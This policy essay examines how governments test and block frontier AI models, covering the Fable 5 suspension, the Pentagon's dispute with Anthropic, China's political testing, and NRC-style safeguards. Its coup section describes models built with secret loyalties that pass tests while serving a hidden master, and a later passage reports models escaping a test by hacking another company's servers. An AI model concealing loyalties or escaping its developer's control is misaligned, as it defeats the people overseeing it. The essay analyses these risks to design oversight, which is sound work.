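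That worry could justify restricting Mythos, but the evidence against Fable looks weak. Anthropic later used the method from Amazon's report to test its own models and several others. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response "way out of line" with it.

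It is disputed whether the government evaluated the model before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's function. He confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by several departments and said none was required.

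The government has published no such evaluation, and less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. Even the quickest tests at Britain's AI Security Institute take a few days. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the findings known to the public suggest that the government's own testers did not supply the case for shutting the model down.

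Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the letter also allowed those organisations' foreign employees to use it. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

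Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for its future models and to report malicious activity. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". A dispute over one jailbreak therefore gave the government lasting leverage over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

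OpenAI soon accepted a delay without being ordered to. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. The administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Sam Altman told staff that this arrangement was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model".

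Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared the launch in July after technical testing. The delay lasted about two weeks, and the testing may have been worthwhile. But officials chose the customers and decided how long the delay would last, without public criteria or a formal decision that anyone could challenge in court. A person familiar with the Fable order had predicted this result, telling Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

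### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier dispute was with a customer, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

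That autumn, the department asked for a contract that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically or see how the department used the model, so it had to rely on the contract alone.

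The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and called his concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

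Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on March 3, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

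Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. It relied largely on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its software after delivery. In court, the government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic's hostility in the press meant the department could not trust the company to protect its models' integrity.

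Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken the procurement law it had used against the company. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

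Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

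The Washington court had deferred to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the risk of financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. If both rulings stand, defence contractors can do other business with Anthropic but cannot use Claude for Pentagon work.

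The government's basic argument has some force, because voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. But the department could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. Instead it tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, which went much further than switching suppliers.

Just Security notes that some observers saw the Fable order as a continuation of this quarrel. The evidence is mixed. The government restricted OpenAI that same month, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic once the company changed its filter. But only Anthropic received a formal order, from an administration that had publicly denounced it four months earlier. Lutnick published no standard that outsiders could use to judge how the two companies were treated, so even an honest official would struggle to prove that politics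 played no part.

### Political tests in China

China has gone furthest in joining safety testing to control of speech. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require providers that offer services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

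In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee explained how to do the assessment in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of core socialist values, which include undermining national unity and damaging the country's image, along with terrorism and pornography. Another group covers discrimination, and another covers violations of rights such as privacy.

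The developer, or an outside assessor it hires, runs the main tests:

- It writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

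The last test, which limits refusals, is the most revealing because a cautious developer could otherwise pass the first two by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all. The model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics and give acceptable answers.

The developer sends its results to the regulator, whose officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) reported that many of their questions concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, asked other companies for advice, and took months to pass. The process was therefore unpredictable even though the pass marks were written down.

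The effects can spread abroad, since many Chinese models are available for anyone to download. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models.

That finding is useful to an American agency deciding whether to buy DeepSeek. It also shows that American government testers already measure political content, at least in foreign models. In July 2025 Trump issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A future administration could define neutrality quite differently.

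American law still makes the Chinese system hard to copy. An agency that blocked a model's release because of the political views in its output would face a strong First Amendment challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The government could influence models more easily through purchasing, because it has more freedom to choose what it buys. A developer that wants federal customers may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

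### How AI could help a small group seize power

A more extreme fear is that control over advanced AI could let a few people take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They point out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the plotters would no longer need those people.

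Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal order needs ten officials to cooperate and each is 70% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If AI that always complies replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49%. Real officials watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the order is still more likely to be carried out when fewer of them have to agree.

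Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A head of state might replace soldiers or officials with systems that obey the president even when an order is illegal.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model. It would behave normally in tests and in ordinary use but serve a hidden master when it mattered. Because AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
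- A small group could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match, such as planning, weapons design, persuasion or hacking.

*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* applies the last of these to Anthropic's model. In its scenario, an army already depends on autonomous weapons. During a constitutional crisis, someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else disables some of those weapons and takes over others.

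Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, and the argument depends on future systems that can replace a large part of an army or a government. Exclusive access may be short-lived, because open models have recently matched the cyber abilities of closed ones within months. But a lead of a few months may be enough, because a coup can be over in days.

The force of the argument depends on whether a government tests models, buys them or owns them. Testing gives a government early access, but a few weeks' head start seems unlikely to bring down a democracy. If officials could also block a release indefinitely while their own agencies kept using the model, they would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The NSA would be in the most delicate position, because it would judge how well a model can hack while having its own reasons to use one that hacks well.

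A government that buys models can ask for versions with fewer limits. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one person controls too much of it. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful. The clause does not permit a coup, but a president planning to stay in power illegally would choose lawyers willing to call the plan lawful.

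State ownership of the developers, which the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require officials to study, would remove another obstacle. At present, a president who wanted a model with a secret loyalty would need people at a private company to build it and keep quiet. If the state owned the only frontier developer, the people who build, test and use the model could all be in the same chain of command. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

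The same argument also supports some government testing. Finding a secret loyalty takes skilled people with deep access to the model, and a company whose executives had planted it would not grant that access. Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee frontier developers more closely and to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. A CAISI team that answers only to the president could catch a disloyal company executive but would be poorly placed to report disloyalty by the president.

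### State and corporate power compared

One reply to these fears is that the power is already concentrated in private companies. Executives at the few frontier developers know about new abilities long before any official does. Anthropic itself chose the first Mythos partners. Reddie argues that companies have become "de facto gatekeepers" for technology of strategic importance, and that their commercial incentives may not match the public's interests.

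| | Government that controls testing | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Models from every developer, for as long as access lasts | Its own models, from the start of training |
| How it can pressure others | Block a release, cancel contracts, prosecute | Refuse service, raise prices, lobby |
| How it can shape what models say | Through its standards and purchases | Directly, through training |
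| Who can remove its leaders | Voters; Congress, by impeachment | The board and, in some companies, shareholders |
| How others can avoid it | Move abroad or win in court | Use a competitor |
| Most likely route to a seizure of power | AI loyal to the head of state | Secret loyalties; powerful models kept for internal use |

The more immediate danger from officials is coercion, because the state has more force at its disposal than a company does. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon two uses of Claude, but the Pentagon could use other models instead, whereas the government could shut down Anthropic's best product worldwide in an evening. A company can act in secret more easily than the state can, because it can change a model during training without telling anyone. The danger from a company is therefore that nobody notices what it is doing until it is too late.

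Competition limits corporate power only while there are several competitors. A testing system could reduce their number, because a large company can wait eight weeks for approval more easily than a small one. Companies can also use the state against each other. Amazon's warning about Fable may have been sincere, and the company says governments often ask its advice on security. But a competitor with worse motives could give the same warning, and an official with 24 hours to decide would have trouble telling whether it was sincere.

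A government and an AI developer could also combine their power. A president who trusts one developer could approve its models quickly and buy them for the armed forces, and in return its executives could provide what the president wanted. A small group that controlled both the models and the army would be more dangerous than either the government or the company alone. That is a reason to have testers whom neither the president nor the company's chief executive can silence.

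### What a testing law would add

Supporters of a testing law can also point out that the government coerced Anthropic without one. It used export controls and procurement law, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and delayed OpenAI with only a request. The government would keep all of these powers if Congress rejected a testing bill. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

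The reply is correct about the present, but a badly written law could still make things worse. Export control fits AI models poorly, so officials who use it risk losing in court. A broad licensing law would give them a much safer legal basis. If they had to approve about 30 important models a year, they would also have about 30 chances a year to ask for a favour. In June 2026, by contrast, they had to justify an exceptional step, and both Republicans and Democrats questioned Kessler about how his bureau worked.

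A well-written law could narrow the discretion that officials have now. Anthropic asks for this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The argument is self-interested, but a company with no product at stake could also make it.

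The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have changed what happened to Fable. The act's emergency power covers help with a cyberattack only if that help is not publicly available. According to Anthropic's evidence, several older models offered the same help, so the jailbreak would not have qualified. Anthropic would normally have had notice and a chance to fix its filter, and then a hearing.

The bill limits the use of other laws only when the purpose is to address a catastrophic risk, so the government could still have stopped Mythos by citing Chinese espionage. A stricter clause could close that gap but might also prevent officials from acting against a real spy.

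A law that limits officials has to restrict the subjects they may test as well as the procedure they follow. China's standard is precise, with numerical pass marks for political answers, but a developer can follow its rules exactly and still build a tool of censorship. Congress could limit the blocking power to specified physical and financial harms and forbid testers from considering a developer's public statements or the political views in its model's answers.

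Courts would have to enforce those limits, and they can be slow. Judge Lin's ruling came six months after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security, and it might do the same in a dispute over a dangerous model. A testing law would also leave government purchasing largely unchanged. Even with the FRONTIER Act in force, Hegseth could have demanded the same contract from Anthropic and issued the same designation when the company refused.

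## Safeguards that divide the power to test from the power to block

Most proposals for limiting such abuse divide the work, so that the people who test a model cannot also decide what happens to it. A good design has to prevent four failures: a private tester goes easy on the developer that pays it, an agency is too weak to test, officials suppress findings, and officials withhold approval to punish a company. Protecting against one failure can make another more likely. For example, requiring a court to approve every block limits the harm a vindictive official can do, but it also leaves a dangerous model online for longer when an honest official tries to block it.

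### One office tests and another decides

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the secret threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that outside institutions run for the government. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

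Such centers could help with two of the failures. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. The extra step would take time, and the executive order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable because the centers already have defence contracts. Those contracts are also a weakness, because in spring 2026 a laboratory that depended on Pentagon money would have had reason to fear reporting that Anthropic's models were safe.

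Separating the offices achieves little if the one that can block a model can ignore the one that tests it. When the government suspended Fable 5, CAISI was responsible for testing and another part of the Commerce Department controlled exports, but no published CAISI finding supported the order. A law could require the official to get the testers' written finding before blocking a model, except in a short emergency, and to explain any departure from it. The official could still overrule the testers, but a judge or a congressional committee could then compare the order with the evidence.

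### Separating promotion from safety

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the commission into the NRC and a research and development agency. Both opened on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor bodies. The research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

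AI testing in the United States has a similar conflict of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American exports and also houses CAISI, which Lutnick made the industry's main contact in government. The three main bills would put the new regulator in the same department. The June 2026 House draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it under the Commerce Secretary. Separating CAISI from the department entirely would cost money and temporarily disrupt its work, though it has only about 30 people to move.

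The NRC's recent history suggests that a split gives limited protection against a president who wants both halves of the government to promote the industry. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and cap its fees, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. In 2026 the NRC revised its oversight of plants. It expects the changes to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, and justifies the cut by citing the plants' strong performance. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the administration was pushing a reorganisation that would strengthen the licensing of advanced reactors while reducing safety monitoring.

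The agency is also phasing out the mock terrorist attacks it stages at every plant every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) treats this as part of the president's growing interference. It is too early to know whether the plants will become less safe, but giving inspection to a separate agency has not kept the White House's priorities out of it.

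### A judge before the block or after it

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that officials had to improvise the Fable 5 order under laws Congress wrote for other purposes, with "no due process for the affected company". He takes no position on whether the order was wise. A law could provide due process either before or after a block.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department has to persuade a court before it can block a model, and the model stays available in the meantime. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can block a model first, and the company has to challenge the order. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also lets officials act first, but the government has to go to court to keep the order in force. A senior official could halt a model at once,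 but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but it would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or about to happen.

Whether officials should act first depends on the expected losses from waiting and from blocking. Suppose a suspect model, if dangerous, has a 1% chance each day of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million a day. Suppose also that blocking it costs the developer $50 million a week, or about $7 million a day. If *p* is the chance that officials are right about the danger, each day of waiting costs 10*p* and each day of blocking costs 7(1 − *p*), in millions of dollars. Officials should therefore act first when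 *p* is above about 41%. If the possible damage were $10 billion, that threshold would fall to about 7%.

The calculation assumes that officials are honest. If an official is acting out of spite, what matters is how long the order lasts before someone has to defend it. At $7 million a day, a 72-hour order under ARI's rule would cost the company $21 million. A full 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would cost $315 million, although the company would normally get notice and could demand a hearing sooner. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days. Under ARI's rule, the government would have had to ask a judge within three days to extend them.

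A court-first rule need not be slow. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side. The order usually lasts up to 14 days. A law could let the government obtain one on preliminary evidence and prove its full case later. Speed matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because a court cannot recall the copies afterward.

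ARI's plan suggests that when the government and a developer disagree about whether a safety measure is adequate, the developer should stop until they settle the dispute. An official who wanted to punish a company could hold up a model by continuing to disagree. The MONITOR Act has the same problem, because the regulator can delay without issuing an order that the company could challenge. The remedy is a deadline by which the regulator must approve the model, refuse it in writing or ask a judge for more time.

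### More than one tester

A second tester can catch what the first one missed and makes a bad result harder to hide. ARI would have government staff do all the examinations at first, because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Once a designated official certified that a subject had enough private capacity, the government and an accredited verifier of the developer's choice would both examine each developer in that subject. Later, a government-assigned verifier could take the government's place. Government staff would still do some of the examinations in every subject, to keep their skills and remain able to repeat the verifiers' work.

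Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. Both private and government examiners would rotate and face limits on taking jobs with the companies they examine. If two examiners' results differed markedly, there would be a review and perhaps a new examination.

How much a second tester adds depends on how differently the two work. Suppose each misses a given flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If a third of each tester's misses come from a shared blind spot, the figure rises to about 14%. A second tester also doubles the number of examinations. ARI lists five subjects: weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. With five developers and two testers for each subject, each cycle would require 50 examinations instead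 of 25.

All of ARI's private verifiers would need government accreditation, so an administration determined to suppress a result could pressure both examiners. Silencing an evaluator that needs no accreditation, such as METR when it tests models already on the market, would be harder.

A cheaper arrangement would divide testing by subject. Senator Cantwell's committee aide described one to Roll Call in which government specialists would test for weapons risks and third parties would test for deception and escape. A small agency could then concentrate on the tests that need secret knowledge, and officials would have fewer chances to use a safety test against a company.

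But some dangers fall under both subjects. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, they escaped their developer's control by hacking into another company's servers. Each tester might leave such a case to the other. Nobody in government would check the private testers' work on loss of control, either. ARI avoids this gap by keeping some government examinations in every subject.

### Findings that officials cannot bury

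CAISI could stop publishing its research in 2026 because no law required it to publish. Congress could set an automatic deadline, for example by requiring a public summary within 30 days of each test. ARI wants developers to publish their test results when they release a model, and the regulator to publish every developer's safety framework. The whole law would expire after nine years, and the GAO would review each part of the system before then, so Congress would have to look at the results before renewing it.

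The July FRONTIER bill would send Congress every order that blocks a model. This would expose a punitive order but not a suppressed finding, because officials who ignore a dangerous result issue no order. To detect suppressed findings, Congress would need the test results. The public version would have to leave out details that would help attackers, but members of the intelligence committees could read them. Publishing the criteria for "trusted partners", as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would pose much less security risk and would make it harder for officials to give their friends early access to a model.

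A duty to publish also has to specify what to publish. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency's public inspection reports gave varying amounts of detail to support their findings. Inspectors had to list the documents they had "critically reviewed", but the rules did not make clear what that meant. An AI agency under a similarly vague rule could meet its deadline with a report that gives little detail to support its findings.

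Another safeguard is to send the evidence to officials whom the president cannot dismiss. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains that the June House draft would have let any state attorney general receive all the non-public information produced under the bill's rules on transparency, auditing and verification. State attorneys general would also have shared enforcement with the US attorney general, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". If an administration ignored an alarming audit of a favoured company, a state could have taken the company to court for breaking the law.

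The drawback is that up to 50 more offices would hold the developers' secrets. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and some might sue for publicity. OpenAI's Chris Lehane would also object that states should not make national security decisions, though under this design they could only ask a court to act. A more important limitation is that attorneys general would get their information from developers and private verifiers. The provisions do not obviously cover CAISI's own test results, and classified findings would probably stay in Washington. Attorneys general are therefore a better check on officials who ignore a private audit than on officials who suppress the results of a government test.

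### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Individual testers need protection too, because someone who works beside a company's staff for years may start to share their views. The NRC has dealt with this problem since 1978, when it began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Until then, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*. The NRC now has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They read control room logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers about safety concerns. They can start enforcement action with a regional manager's approval.

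The plant does not pay its inspectors directly. Instead, the NRC bills it for all the hours that an inspector is on duty there (eCFR, *Payment of fees*, 2026). NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the hourly rate from $318 to $337, mainly because the agency's overheads are spread over fewer staff. At that rate, an inspector on duty for 1,800 hours a year would cost the plant about $607,000. The inspector's salary does not depend on whether the plant's operator likes the report. The agency does depend on the industry, which must supply $819 million of its $972 million budget for 2026. But most of that money comes from annual fees that do not vary with what inspectors find.

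The NRC has paid resident inspectors on a special salary scale since 1981, when it was struggling to recruit and keep good ones. In 2025 the top two grades on the scale ran from $99,028 to $148,934 before local adjustments. A 2026 job notice for senior inspectors at plants in New Jersey and Minnesota added local adjustments of 28% to 29%. It also offered a possible retention payment of 15% a year and a one-off relocation payment of 15% or 30%.

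The agency limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, but it has repeatedly raised the limit, from three years to five in 1981 and to seven in 1997. In September 2025 the commission raised it to ten because it was having trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). In *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) had supported the change, arguing that the job was hard to fill because inspectors had to move at least every seven years.

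The GAO had warned about this in 1983. Inspectors said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, and the NRC estimated that a forced move would cost each of them $7,700 on average. When the agency began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, the share of reactor inspectors who left in a year rose from 3.5% to 17%. The GAO recommended encouraging moves but not requiring them. It also noted that Canada had kept inspectors at its plants for about 20 years without compulsory rotation and had found no possible cases of lost objectivity. There is therefore little evidence that rotation prevents capture, though lost objectivity is hard to detect.

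The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires managers to watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and to record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both "partiality and antagonism", so it also covers an inspector with a grudge against the plant. The agency discourages inspectors from socialising with plant staff, makes them disclose earlier relationships and their finances, and restricts which securities they may own. In an early case, it suspended an inspector for 30 days without pay for accepting free tickets from a utility employee.

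An independent office can investigate if these protections seem to fail. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings. It did not substantiate the complaint, and found that the supervisor had sometimes come to agree with the inspector.

Much of this would suit evaluators inside AI companies. The government could bill each developer for the evaluators' time and bar the evaluators from owning AI shares. Two evaluators at each of five developers would cost $3.5 million a year, at $350,000 a person. It would also be useful for evaluators to spend a week at a competitor. One nuclear inspector told the GAO that it was easier to judge whether a plant was clean enough after seeing other plants. Similarly, an evaluator who had seen several companies' test procedures could more easily tell which company was careless, though the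 companies would worry about their secrets.

AI evaluators would need different rotation rules from reactor inspectors. Detailed knowledge of one model goes out of date much faster than knowledge of a reactor, so moving evaluators every two years might lose little expertise. But with only about five frontier developers, an evaluator would soon have been assigned to most of them. The inspectors' pay scheme would not transfer well either, since a 15% bonus does little to close the gap between government and AI company salaries.

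The NRC's resident inspectors mostly watch a nuclear plant's own staff at work, so two similar evaluators at an AI company could not do all the government's testing. ARI wants standing teams to examine a developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and separate teams to test its models. The first teams can find tests the developer skipped, and the second can find dangers the developer failed to act on. Both would need the legal authority that NRC inspectors have and METR's team at Anthropic lacks.

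### Which safeguards cover which failures

| Safeguard | Lenient tester paid by the developer | Agency too weak to test | Findings suppressed by those in office | Approval withheld as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tester and decider | Helps if the tester takes no money from developers | Helps if the tester already has skilled staff | Helps a little, because a second office knows the result | Helps if the decider must explain any departure from the finding |
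| Regulator outside the department that promotes the industry | No effect | May make it worse during the move | Helps a little; the president still controls both | Little effect |
| Court approval before a block | No effect | Makes it worse, because the agency must prove its case first | No effect | Strong, if the developer needs no prior approval |
| Court review within days of a block | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Strong against an order; weak against delay |
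| Two testers for each subject | Strong if the developer does not choose or pay both | Helps, if enough skilled testers exist | Helps if both can publish | Helps, by providing a second opinion |
| Division by subject | No effect | Helps, by reducing the agency's work | May make it worse for secret weapons tests | Helps a little, by narrowing what officials test |
| Duty to publish and report to Congress | Helps, because others can check the work | Exposes the weakness but does not cure it | Strong, except for classified results | Helps, by making delays visible |
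| Access for state attorneys general | Helps a little | Little effect | Helps with private audits; weak for government tests | Little effect |
| Resident evaluators on the NRC model | Strong | Helps if the pay attracts enough people | Little effect | Helps a little, by screening for antagonism |

Several plausible combinations of safeguards leave a gap. A separate tester and a fast court would protect a company from an unjustified block, but without a duty to report, officials could hide a bad result about a company they favoured. No judge would hear about it because there would be no order to review. If the law also required prior approval but set no deadline, officials could punish a company by delaying approval with requests for more tests.

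If developers choose and pay all the private testers, publishing the results and giving state attorneys general access to them will only show more people the same lenient report. Paying testers centrally and having the government repeat tests would solve most of this problem.

Dividing the tests by subject and then exempting secret results from publication would leave weapons tests with the least outside scrutiny. Adding a second team with security clearances and requiring reports to the intelligence committees would reduce that risk. None of these combinations would work well on CAISI's current budget, because such a small agency would produce too few findings for others to check.
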